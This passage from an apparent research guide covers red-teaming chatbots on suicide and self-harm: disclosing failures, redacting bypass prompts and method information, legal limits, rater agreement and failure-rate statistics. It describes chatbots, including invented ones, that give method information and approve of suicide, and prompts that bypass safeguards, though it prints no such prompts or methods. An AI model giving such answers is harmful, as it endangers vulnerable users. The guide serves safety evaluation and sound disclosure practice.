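The form was not designed with suicide in mind. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For a test with an invented user, the answer to the first will usually be no, and the second does not cover a user in crisis who has no bad intent, so the evaluator should explain the urgency in the description. Some of the databases publish what they receive, so the evaluator should send those a version without prompts or transcripts.

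*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposed disclosure centres where developers and agencies subscribe to reports about particular models or types of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade the reports for seriousness, notify every affected company at once and help researchers publish after a limited delay. Independent grading matters because developers currently judge how serious their own failures are, often by rules they don't publish. For suicide and self-harm, the clearinghouse would need clinicians as well as security specialists.

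British agencies have given companies more modest advice. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers how to adapt the disclosure of software flaws to AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises its recommendations, which include a clear scope and a unique number for each report. The agencies left open how companies should handle attacks that work on several models.

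Legal protection matters because testing for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage such work by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal safety flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published standard terms to protect testers. A company that adopts these terms promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, exempts them from some of its terms of use and supports them if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. These protections cover only systems the company owns or controls, so an evaluator testing a companion app built on another firm's model may need protection from both companies.

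### When nobody answers

A reporting route is only useful if somebody reads the reports. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested OpenAI's reporting form for users in the European Union. Researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they used it for two chats with ChatGPT-5, one about eating disorders and one about suicide and self-harm. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers, each on a separate form, and then checked the account's email for replies for two weeks.

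OpenAI replied once, on 24 September, without identifying the report it was answering, addressing the harmful answers or explaining what the user could do next. CCDH published no comment from OpenAI on the finding, although the company had commented on *Fake Friend* a month before the test. The news service MLex covered the finding in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025), while the Commission was still deciding whether to designate ChatGPT.

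All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have grouped them and sent a single reply. CCDH counted emails and didn't repeat the conversations later, so OpenAI could also have acted on the reports without writing back. The test still shows that a teenager who reports a dangerous answer may hear almost nothing, which is poor treatment of someone who may be in danger, even if the company acts on the report. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rely on the public form alone.

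Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they worry about liability, since a written record of a known flaw could help someone who later sues them. To get a company's attention, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to contact employees they knew personally, which most evaluators can't do.

An evaluator who gets no human reply within a week or two should try a second address and a named member of the safety team, then approach CERT or a regulator. Each message should repeat the original deadline, because extending it would reward the company for ignoring the first message. When the deadline passes, the evaluator can publish the results along with the dates of every message and reply. A company's silence doesn't justify printing the bypass prompts, because the product's users would bear the harm. CCDH put pressure on OpenAI by reporting that the company hadn't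 replied, which any evaluator can do safely.

### Publishing early without the prompts

The case for publishing at once is that people are already using the product, and a warning would let parents, schools and clinicians act before the developer fixes it. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that indicate a suicidal plan or intent. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of them, a rate invented for illustration, that would be 1,200 people a week, or about 15,000 over a 90-day wait if we count people again each week they return. An early warning wouldn't reach everyone.

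One reason to wait before publishing is that some readers may try to reproduce the failure. They may succeed even without the prompts, because they will know from the report which chatbot gives out method information. The developer also needs time to fix the failure without causing new problems.

How long an evaluator waits before publishing should usually depend on how users come across the failure. If it appears in ordinary conversation, users are already running into it by accident, and secrecy protects few of them. This resembles a software flaw that attackers are already using, so Project Zero's seven-day deadline seems a better model than its 90-day one. If the failure appears only after an elaborate bypass prompt, few people will come across it by accident, and the evaluator can wait the full 90 days before publishing anything.

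In a trial that Willis announced in 2025, Project Zero warns the public about a flaw without giving technical information that would help an attacker. Within about a week of reporting the flaw to the vendor, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product and the dates of the report and the deadline.

An evaluator's early notice can include the version tested, the general type of harm, the failure rate and its definition, and where to find help. It should leave out the prompts, the conditions that made the model fail, and everything the model said about methods of suicide or self-harm. Some readers will find the failure anyway, so the developer should have the full report before the notice appears. Researchers who want to check the result can apply for the withheld material later.

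### An example timeline

Suppose a university team tests two chatbots, Alder and Birch, made by different companies. In 100 ordinary conversations with each, Alder gives method information in six and Birch in none. With a bypass prompt, Alder gives it in 31 of 100 conversations and Birch in 22. The team decides to warn the public about Alder after a week, because ordinary users can come across method information by accident. It decides to wait the full 90 days before publishing anything about Birch.

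| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4–8 January 2027 | – | The team runs the tests and saves transcripts, dates and version details. Clinicians confirm the ratings. |
| 12 January | 0 | The team sends each company a private report with its own product's results, the bypass prompts and the publication date of 12 April. |
| 15 January | 3 | Alder's maker replies with a case number. Birch's maker sends an automatic reply. |
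| 19 January | 7 | The team publishes a one-page notice about Alder with the failure rate in ordinary conversations and helpline details. It contains no prompts. |
| 26 January | 14 | Birch's maker still hasn't answered. The team writes to a named safety employee and sends the report to CERT and the national regulator. |
| 1 March | 48 | Alder's maker announces a repair and withdraws the old version. |
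| 5 March | 52 | The team finishes retesting Alder. It finds no failures in 300 ordinary conversations, but nine in 300 with new bypass prompts, and sends the results to Alder's maker. |
| 30 March | 77 | The team sends both companies the findings it will publish and asks for comments by 7 April. |
| 8 April | 86 | The team runs a final check. Alder still fails occasionally with bypass prompts, and Birch hasn't improved. |
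| 12 April | 90 | The team publishes the paper, with failure rates before and after the repair and a log of its contacts with both companies. The bypass prompts and all method information stay out. |
| 12 May | 120 | The team tests both products again. The prompts still work on Birch, so they stay private, and the team adds the new results to the paper's web page. |

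## Deciding what to print, describe or leave out

By April, the team that tested Alder and Birch has more than 1,000 saved conversations and a paper to finish. It has decided to leave out the bypass prompts and all method information. The records also include details of who the imaginary users were, how the chatbots treated them, which versions answered and what the clinicians thought. If the team leaves all of that out too, readers will have nothing to judge. Most of it is safe to publish in some form, but the right form depends on the part of the record.

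### The parts of a test record

In this table, to categorise something means to name its type and nothing more, as in "instructions".

| Part | What it adds to accountability | Main danger in publishing it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Shows who could run into the failure | Readers may identify with a vivid character | Paraphrase: give the age group, general difficulties and level of risk |
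| Prompts | Show whether a real user might have written them | Someone may reuse wording that worked | Categorise them, and withhold the text of any that drew a harmful answer |
| Order of turns | Shows whether the model ignored an earlier warning | The sequence may be what got past the safeguard | Paraphrase: say what the user had already told the model |
| Answer text | Proves the failure directly | It can contain encouragement as well as method information | Paraphrase, and quote a few words only if the wording is in dispute |
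| Method information | Shows how severe the failure was | Someone may use it | Withhold the content and categorise the type |
| Tone | Shows whether the model encouraged the user | Readers may take approval of suicide to heart | Paraphrase in the terms the raters used |
| Product and version | Shows which company is responsible, and for what | An obscure product may gain users | Print, except for some obscure apps |
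| Date | Lets others match the result to a version | Almost none | Print |
| Rating | Shows how serious clinicians thought the failure was | It can confirm that dangerous information is correct | Print the severity and withhold any verdict on accuracy |

If an ordinary message gets a model to give information about methods, anyone who copies it can use it to bypass the model's safeguards, even if nobody designed it for that. Prompts that drew safe answers are less of a problem, as long as they don't mention a method. But a paper shouldn't print one of these and then explain how a prompt that drew a harmful answer differed from it, because that difference is what got past the safeguards.

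The rating is usually the safest part of the record to print, but a rating of accuracy can add to the risk. A chatbot's answer about a method may be wrong, which gives readers some reason to doubt it. A paper removes that doubt if it adds that a doctor found the answer accurate. Schoene and Canca had a doctor confirm that acting on the chatbots' claims could be lethal. This strengthened their case, but such a confirmation is dangerous to print near any description of the claims. A model that gives incorrect instructions has still failed, so the paper can report how specific the answer was and leave its accuracy to the private report for the developer.

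### Earlier standards for harmful text

The obvious starting point is *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and three colleagues. They ask authors to include content warnings, correct false claims where they appear, and protect the dignity and privacy of people in the data. The paper includes HARMCHECK, a short checklist where authors record what they did about each point.

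Kirk and colleagues were thinking mainly of hate speech, misinformation and stereotypes. They say that child abuse and terrorism material probably needs extra safeguards because it is so severe. The same reasoning applies to suicide methods, and two of their suggestions could do harm if an evaluator applied them to information about methods.

One way to redact text is to replace slurs and the names of targeted groups with bracketed placeholders and keep the rest of the sentence, so that readers can still see how it works. This makes sense for hate speech, where much of the harm is in the words removed. In a set of instructions, the remaining words can reveal the steps or narrow down the method, so it is safer to replace the whole passage with a single label.

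The second is to correct false claims. An evaluator should correct a chatbot's claim that a user will never feel better, but not its mistaken instructions for suicide or self-harm, because the correction would give readers accurate instructions.

Their advice on software applies better here. They suggest that teams build their programs using dummy text and bring in the harmful text only when they need it. A team can write its paper the same way, with labels in place of the harmful text starting in the first draft. The dangerous passages then never get into shared documents, emails or slides, so nobody has to track them down later.

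*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues, includes model answers that contained dangerous technical detail. In one, a model described how to make a toxic substance. The paper prints just enough of that answer to show the detail was there, and cuts it off before the key steps.

This is a reasonable compromise for a weapon, where most of the danger is in the steps, but it isn't strict enough for suicide, where naming a method may itself be harmful. The 30% rise in deaths by the same method, described earlier, followed news stories that reported how a celebrity had died, and presumably few of those stories gave full instructions. An excerpt that stopped just before the instructions would probably already have named the method. Evaluators of suicide answers should therefore report clinicians' ratings, instead of printing an excerpt, to show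 that the detail was present.

Feffer and colleagues offer more direct evidence on prompts. They ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models to measure how much a red-teamer's instructions affect the results. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model. A reader who knows nothing about how a test was set up therefore can't tell whether a high failure rate reflects a bad model or an unusually tough test.

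Feffer and colleagues recommend describing instructions when the exact wording is too dangerous to release. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which instructions differ, including their length, how specific the topic is and whether they define harm. Evaluators can describe their prompts in the same way, but they should describe the whole set, not just the prompts that worked. For example, reporting that all the messages were between 10 and 80 words long helps readers understand a test, but reporting the length of only the successful messages would help someone trying to repeat them.

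### A redaction procedure

It's tempting to start with the most shocking answer and build the paper around it. Starting with the claim avoids this.

1. State the claim in one sentence that names the product and the behaviour and gives the failure rate.
2. Find the least text that proves the claim. Begin with a paraphrase, and add a quotation only if a fair-minded reader would otherwise have good reason to reject the claim.
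3. Remove method information. Replace each whole passage with a label for its type, and use the same few labels throughout the paper.
4. Remove bypass prompts, including ordinary messages that drew harmful answers and any explanation of why they worked.
5. Check whether readers could guess what is missing.
6. Ask a suicide-prevention specialist and someone who has lived through a suicidal crisis to read the result.

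The second step allows quotation because disputes are sometimes about the exact wording. For example, a developer may say that its chatbot expressed concern, while the evaluator thinks the reply was cold. Quoting six or seven harmless words may settle the dispute. If the disputed words approve of suicide, a paraphrase is still better, and the developer can check it against its own copy of the reply.

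Labels that replace details of a method should be general, such as "method information: instructions", and should not distinguish one method from another. Researchers who anonymise interviews often give each person a consistent code, so that readers can follow "Participant 4" through a paper, but doing this with methods is risky. If "Method 4" appears in 15 examples, a reader can collect a clue from each and work out what the method is.

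Readers can often guess a redacted word more easily than the person who removed it expects. A black bar shows the word's length, and the grammar around it rules out some possibilities. An article title in the reference list may contain the missing word. A black box drawn over text in a PDF sometimes leaves the words underneath, where anyone can copy them.

A team can test its redactions by showing, say, 20 redacted passages to a colleague who hasn't seen the originals and asking what is missing. A second colleague guesses from the labels alone, since some guesses will be right only because they are obvious. If the first colleague gets nine right and the second gets two, the surrounding text is revealing what was removed. Both should know beforehand what the exercise involves and be free to refuse, since it asks them to think about methods.

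The two outside readers come last because they should see what the public will see. Showing them the original answers would expose them to harm for no benefit. The specialist can look for usable detail and for passages that might encourage imitation. Someone who has been suicidal may notice other things, such as a sentence that would have felt like permission at the time. One person can't speak for everyone with that experience, so a second reader who has been suicidal is worth having if the team can find one. The team should pay them and make it easy for them to stop.

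If either reader objects to a passage, the team should cut it unless the claim depends on it. If the claim does depend on it, the team can usually move the passage to the private report and make a slightly weaker claim in public.

### An example of bad and good redaction

The record below comes from one of the six ordinary conversations in which Alder gave method information. Alder is invented, and the labels in capitals don't replace any real text.

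| Part | The team's private record |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Alder 3, free consumer app |
| Date | 6 January 2027 |
| Simulated user | A man of 34 who has lost his job, sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends |
| Prompts | [MESSAGES ABOUT DISTRESS], [STATEMENT OF SUICIDAL THOUGHTS], [REQUEST FOR METHOD INFORMATION] |
| Order of turns | The statement of suicidal thoughts came before the request |
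| Answer text | [SYMPATHETIC OPENING], [METHOD INFORMATION: COMPARISON], [METHOD INFORMATION: INSTRUCTIONS], [APPROVAL OF THE PLAN], [HELPLINE NUMBER] |
| Tone | Warm throughout |
| Rating | High potential for harm, from all three clinicians, with [VERDICT ON ACCURACY] |

A team in a hurry might open the transcript, black out the worst words and print the rest. In this version, the labels stand for words that the team would have left in:

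> We asked Alder, "[EXACT WORDING OF THE REQUEST]". It told the user, "[APPROVAL OF THE PLAN]", and recommended ██████, which it described as "[COMPARISON WITH OTHER METHODS]". It continued, "First, [OPENING STEP], and then ██████." A doctor confirmed the advice was accurate.

A team that followed the procedure would start with its claim, which is that Alder sometimes gives method information in ordinary conversation, even to users who have said they are suicidal. To prove this, it has to show what type of information Alder gave and what the user had already said. It doesn't need any of Alder's words. The result might be:

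> Alder gave method information in 6 of 100 ordinary conversations (95% interval 3% to 12%). In one, a simulated man in his thirties had already said he was thinking about suicide. Alder compared methods, gave instructions specific enough to follow, and warmly approved of his plan. It gave a helpline number only at the end. Three clinicians each rated the answer as having high potential for harm. We tested version 3 in the free app on 6 January 2027. We sent the full conversation to the company on 12 January and have not published it.

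The first version gives readers less evidence, although quoting the chatbot makes it look more open. It omits the model version, the date and the failure rate, so the company could reply that the answer was a one-off from an old model. It also doesn't tell readers that the user had said he was suicidal, which is why Alder's answer is so bad.

The first version is also much more dangerous. Readers may be able to identify the method under the first black bar from the comparison and the opening step, and the doctor's confirmation gives them reason to rely on it. The first version prints the exact request, so anyone can try it on Alder. It quotes the chatbot's approving sentence with nothing to contradict it.

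Readers of the second version have to trust the team's paraphrase. The team can reduce this problem by giving other people ways to check the withheld text, as the next section discusses. It can cover the other five failures in a table that counts them by type, adding a second example only if one of them went wrong in a different way.

### Conference and journal rules

Authors sometimes worry that a conference will reject a paper that omits transcripts. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, has rules that give reasons both to include them and to withhold them. Its 2026 main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) says every submission should come with enough information to reproduce its results. It also tells authors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, and prohibits circulating research that facilitates illegal activity.

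The NeurIPS rules allow authors to withhold some material. Authors can meet the reproducibility requirement partly with descriptions, and NeurIPS asks in its handbook that those who release a new dataset state any restrictions on access. Code should ideally run as submitted, and authors must explain why if it doesn't. NeurIPS gives special hardware and paid-for software as example reasons, but doesn't present them as the only ones. An evaluator could submit the real test program with harmless prompts, such as questions about vitamins, so that reviewers could run it from start to finish without seeing anything dangerous.

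NeurIPS submissions must be anonymous, and reviewers must be able to follow links without revealing who they are, so a gated repository that asks applicants for their names would break the rules during review. It's simpler to submit a clearly labelled, redacted sample as supplementary material and ask the organisers how a reviewer who needs more could see it. Reviewers must keep submitted data confidential and mustn't give it to unapproved language models, but it still isn't sensible to send every volunteer reviewer the full transcripts.

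NeurIPS also expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. This is hard to do when the procedure excludes harmful answers, as many do. The evaluator can explain this in the paper and give the dates they contacted the company.

Authors who print slightly too much or too little detail are unlikely to have their paper rejected for it. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a way to recommend changes, with rejection reserved for rare and gross violations. In the past, authors whose papers were rejected on those grounds received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. Serious violations of the ethics code can have worse consequences, including the paper losing its published status and the authors' institutions being notified.

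Journals vary too much for one rule to cover them. A medical journal may ask authors to follow the CHART checklist, which requests every prompt and every response. The best time to raise this is in the cover letter, before an editor has sent the paper to reviewers with a request for the missing files. Many journals also require a statement about data availability, which could read:

> We have not published the full conversations because they contain information that could help someone harm themselves. The paper describes every type of prompt and answer, and the supplement contains the rating guide and the score for each conversation.

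A score for each conversation is usually safe to release and lets readers recalculate the failure rate. It is less safe if the file also describes each prompt, because readers could then sort by score to see which types of prompt were most effective at causing failures.

### "The information is already online"

People who favour printing everything often argue that redaction makes a paper harder to check and protects nobody, because a determined reader can find the same facts with a search engine. This is the best argument for fuller publication, and it's partly right, because much of what chatbots say about methods is probably already online and an evaluator can't remove it.

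Information can be online without a particular person having found it. The British government's press release *Crackdown on those who assist in self-harm* (2025) cites a study of children and adolescents who went to hospital after harming themselves, in which 26% had used the internet in connection with suicide or self-harm. The press release doesn't say what they looked at, and some may have been looking for help. But the figure suggests that most of these young people hadn't searched for anything on the subject. They might still come across a method in a news story about chatbots.

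Finding scattered facts is also harder than reading a summary. Someone who searches has to know what to look for, decide which of several conflicting pages to believe, and apply what they find to their own circumstances. They may also come across a helpline or a survivor's account that discourages them, or they may give up. A chatbot can gather the facts, choose between conflicting sources and fit the answer to the person who asked, all in one reply. A paper that prints the reply gives its readers most of the same convenience.

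Small obstacles matter because suicidal crises are often short. Research has repeatedly found that when a method becomes harder to obtain, deaths by that method fall and many people don't turn to another one, so not everyone in crisis is determined to find a way. This is good evidence that inconvenience can save lives, but the research is about physical access. Withholding a paragraph from a paper will have a smaller effect than restricting a method, because facts are much easier to copy than physical things are to obtain.

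Past news coverage of unfamiliar methods gives a more direct reason for caution. Samaritans describe a case in which a previously unknown method spread through a city after news coverage. Somebody must have known about the method beforehand, but the reporting brought it to people who didn't.

Feffer and colleagues use a version of the "already public" argument well. They note that their attack technique and the instructions they adapted were already in print, so their paper gives attackers little that is new. They apply this reasoning to the technique but still cut the dangerous answers short and keep the full collection off the internet. An evaluator can make the same distinction, because a published testing method is already public but the answers it produces are new text.

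The objection does hold for some material. Warning signs of suicide, the fact that asking about suicide doesn't increase risk, and the general finding that chatbots sometimes fail are widely published, and hiding them would be silly. The evaluator can print a passage if it wouldn't let a reader in crisis do anything they couldn't already do just as easily.

When method information is already easy to find online, readers learn no more about the chatbot from seeing it printed in a paper than from a description, so its availability is not a reason to print it.

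### Legal limits

Several countries make it a crime to encourage or assist suicide or self-harm, and some of these laws cover published text. A researcher who reports a chatbot's failure in good faith is unlikely to be their target. The summary below is only a starting point, so a team that plans to publish or share sensitive material should ask a lawyer in each country involved. NeurIPS suggests law school clinics that specialise in technology, which may suit a team with little money.

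In England and Wales, section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, *Criminal liability for complicity in another's suicide*, has two main tests. The act must be capable of encouraging or assisting suicide or an attempt, and the person must have intended it to do so. Nobody has to die, and the person doesn't need to have anyone particular in mind. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's policy *Suicide* (2010), the maximum sentence is 14 years and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

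Section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies the same two tests to encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It covers publishing online and on paper, whether or not the publisher wrote the content, so the fact that a chatbot wrote it isn't a defence in itself. Linking directly to a page counts as publishing what's on it, so moving a dangerous answer to another website and linking to it gives an evaluator no legal protection.

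The Crime and Policing Act 2026 will replace section 184 with a broader offence that covers any kind of act, including supplying objects. The relevant sections were not yet in force in late August 2026. The new offence still requires intent, and according to the government's 2025 press release, people who discuss self-harm without meaning to encourage it won't be committing a crime.

Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal in the House of Lords to clarify the offence by making the government consult charities, clinicians and lawyers on guidance about it, including the intent requirement. The government replied that the requirement itself was a safeguard, and pointed to updated guidance for prosecutors.

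An evaluator who prints full instructions may meet the first British test, because the text is capable of assisting someone, and would then be relying entirely on a lack of intent. A well-redacted paper should meet neither test. This is a minor benefit of redaction, since prosecution seems very unlikely either way, but it may reassure a university's lawyers.

Australian law defines intent a little differently. The *Criminal Code Amendment (Suicide Related Material Offences) Act 2005* makes it an offence to use the internet or a phone to publish material that counsels or incites suicide, if the person intends it to be used that way. A separate offence covers material that promotes or gives instruction on a particular method. Intending the material to promote the method or provide the instruction is enough for this offence, even if the person doesn't want anyone to die. Someone who prints instructions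 as evidence against a chatbot presumably doesn't intend to instruct anybody, but the Australian wording comes closer to covering research than the British wording does.

Under the Australian Act, people don't commit these offences merely by taking part in public discussion of suicide or euthanasia, or by arguing for changes to the law. This protection doesn't apply if they also have the forbidden intent. The government's explanatory memorandum, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Overview of the bill* (2004), says that the offences will generally not apply to suicide research or prevention material, which is a weaker assurance than an exemption.

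The Act also covers possessing or supplying such material, but only if the person intends someone to use it to commit the main offence. Ordinary storage of test transcripts therefore shouldn't break the law. A team that shares them should still keep a written record of who received them and why, because the record is the best evidence of its intent.

Evaluators may overlook the legal risk in answers about assisted dying. QLS Proctor's *Examining ‘suicide’ in Criminal Code Act* (2024) reports that Australia's Federal Court ruled in November 2023 that "suicide" in these offences includes a death under Victoria's voluntary assisted dying law. A chatbot's answer about assisted dying may therefore fall within the national offences even where assisted dying is legal, and evaluators should redact it as they would any other answer about a method.

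Websites that host the paper have legal duties too, and these may affect an evaluator sooner than the criminal law does. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, British rules that took effect on 8 January 2026 made self-harm content a priority offence for online platforms. Moderators and automated filters check a file's text with little information about why someone uploaded it. A code repository might therefore remove an unredacted appendix that no court would consider criminal, possibly along with the rest of the team's data.

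## Making results checkable when the text is withheld

Readers of a redacted paper have to trust the evaluator's account of what a chatbot said. Critics can object that a company can dismiss a paraphrase more easily than its own product's words, and that an evaluator with a weak study can call almost any clumsy reply harmful without anyone finding out.

The complaint about companies is partly right, since quotations embarrass a developer more than percentages do. But a developer that has received the full conversations in a private report can't honestly say it has no way to check them. The complaint about weak research is more serious, because outsiders can't tell whether a paraphrase is careful.

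The most common weaknesses are missing definitions and missing counts, which printing the transcripts wouldn't fix. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. An evaluator who withholds the text should still publish everything of this kind, because definitions and counts put no one in danger.

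### Defining a harmful answer

Suppose a team audits Cedar, an invented chatbot. The team writes 40 scenarios, each with a different simulated user, and runs each one 25 times, for a total of 1,000 conversations. Clinicians judge the worst answer in each conversation and find 62 of those answers harmful. Readers can't interpret that number until they know what the clinicians counted as harmful.

Wan and colleagues show how much a reported failure rate depends on the evaluator. They gave the same 1,040 answers, from two models, to eight automated evaluators, including a simple search for refusal phrases and several language models acting as judges. The failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator scored the second model as significantly more vulnerable, another scored the first as more vulnerable but without a statistically significant difference, and a human rater found little difference.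 Some evaluators counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, while others counted only text that could plausibly cause harm. One flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human ratings came from a single researcher, so they aren't a gold standard, but the automated evaluators also disagreed with each other.

Refusal is an especially poor test for conversations about suicide. A user may disclose a plan without requesting anything, so the model has nothing to refuse, and it has still failed if it changes the subject. The Cedar team could publish this definition:

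> An answer is harmful if it gives method information, approves of suicide or self-harm, discourages the user from seeking help, or ignores a clear statement of suicidal intent. An answer whose only fault is leaving out a helpline number is poor but not harmful.

The team should write the definition before the first test and publish it with the date it was written. Otherwise, the team could change the definition after seeing the answers, and readers would not know.

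### Severity and agreement between raters

A failure rate also depends on where the evaluator draws the line on a scale. When Wan and colleagues took one judge's scores from 1 to 5 and counted everything from 3 upwards, the failure rate was 4.6%. When they counted only the 5s, it was 1.3%. Evaluators can avoid much of this argument by publishing the count at every level. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm*, used a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. The Cedar team might use four levels:

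| Level | Meaning | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Noticed the risk, was supportive and guided the user to human help | 790 |
| Poor | Left something out but was unlikely to cause harm | 148 |
| Harmful | Approved of suicide or self-harm, discouraged help, or ignored a clear statement of intent | 41 |
| Severe | Gave method information | 21 |

Cedar's maker may argue that ignoring a statement of intent isn't the same as causing harm. Readers who agree can still see that 21 conversations (2.1%) contained method information.

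They also need to know whether other clinicians would have given the same ratings. VERA-MH, the open-source test described earlier, gets fairly consistent ratings by breaking its rubric into narrow questions. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) explain that the judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each of the five areas. The first failure it finds determines the rating for that area, so a developer can see which behaviour caused a bad rating.

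The three clinicians who rated each conversation for Bentley and colleagues gave identical ratings in 336 of 450 cases. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Clinicians can therefore disagree sharply about individual conversations even with an agreement score of 0.77.

Other clinicians have agreed much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight five-point scales. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

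Much of this disagreement was about principle. When rating whether the chatbot kept to its limits, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if it told the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist scored an answer 4, the stricter one scored it 2, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

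Narrow questions probably explain part of the difference between the studies, but the raters differed too. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds and trained them for 90 minutes. Bentley and colleagues' six raters all worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and got feedback between batches. An evaluator can raise an agreement score by hiring like-minded people, so a high score shows that the raters applied a rule consistently but is weak evidence that the rule is right. The Cedar team should report who its clinicians were, who employed them, what training they had, and how many of the 62 harmful ratings were unanimous.

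Automated judges need their own check. The four that Bentley and colleagues tried caught 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. If a judge that catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms had found Cedar's 62 failures, the true number would be about 78. Clinicians should therefore read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed, as well as the ones it failed.

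Commercial interests also belong in the paper. Bentley and colleagues all worked for Spring Health and disclosed equity in Spring Care Inc. A company can benefit when its own test becomes the standard. VERA-MH's openness is a good answer to that concern. Its simulated users, rubric and code are public, and Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's chatbot costs about $220. Critics could read the rubric and run the test themselves even if the team had kept every conversation private.

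### Settings, dates and safe answers

The public record should let another team set up the same test. For Cedar it might read:

> We tested Cedar 2.4 in the free Android app, in English, from London, between 1 and 12 February 2027. We used new adult accounts with memory switched off. Each conversation had up to 20 user messages. The app doesn't let users change the temperature.

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Researchers often set it to zero to make answers more repeatable, but running each prompt once still isn't enough. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero, with failures appearing on some runs of a prompt but not others.

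After the usual redaction checks, a paper can print two or three safe answers that only just passed, such as a reply that noticed the risk but was slow to mention human help. These show readers more about the raters' standards than a perfect answer would.

The CHART checklist for chatbot studies, reproduced in *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, also has items on conflicts of interest, the funders' role, the study protocol, and where readers can get the data. For the last item, an evaluator can write "on application" and link to the rules for applying.

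### The failure rate and its margin of error

Cedar failed in 62 of 1,000 conversations, or 6.2%. If the conversations were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.062 × 0.938 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.76 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would then be about 4.7% to 7.7%.

That interval is too narrow, because 25 runs of the same scenario resemble one another. The failures might fall like this:

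| Harmful answers in 25 runs | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0 | 19 |

Three scenarios account for 37 of the 62 failures. If the team had happened to write milder ones instead, Cedar would have looked much safer.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-scenario correlation. It is 0 if a failure in one run says nothing about the other runs of that scenario, and 1 if all 25 runs always come out the same. For the pattern in the table it is about 0.3. Kaur recommends a standard correction called the design effect:

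design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation = 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2

Dividing 1,000 by 8.2 gives an effective sample of about 122, so the team's 1,000 conversations give an estimate of the failure rate about as precise as 122 independent ones would. The 95% interval widens to about 1.9% to 10.5%, and the paper should report this wider interval first.

Failures can cluster even more than this. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put six very high-risk questions to a general-purpose model 100 times each. It gave 82 direct answers, 81 of them to the same question. By the same formula, the correlation is about 0.8, and the 600 responses carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

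The Cedar team could have got a narrower interval for the same money by writing more scenarios. With 200 scenarios run five times each and the same correlation, the effective sample would be about 455 and the interval about 4.0% to 8.4%. But repeated runs help find scenarios that fail only occasionally. If a scenario fails in 5% of runs, three runs will miss the failure 86% of the time, 25 runs 28% of the time, and 100 runs less than 1% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a single prompt stabilize after about 20 to 50 runs.

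Belli and colleagues recommend 100 simulated users with two conversations each, and think this is enough to account for the variation between runs. This is a sensible design for estimating an average, but it would usually miss a user for whom the chatbot fails one time in 20.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a compromise in which evaluators run every prompt a few times and use the results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts deserve many more runs. Evaluators should leave these extra runs out of the headline failure rate, because the prompts were chosen for seeming likely to fail and including them would make the chatbot look worse than it is.

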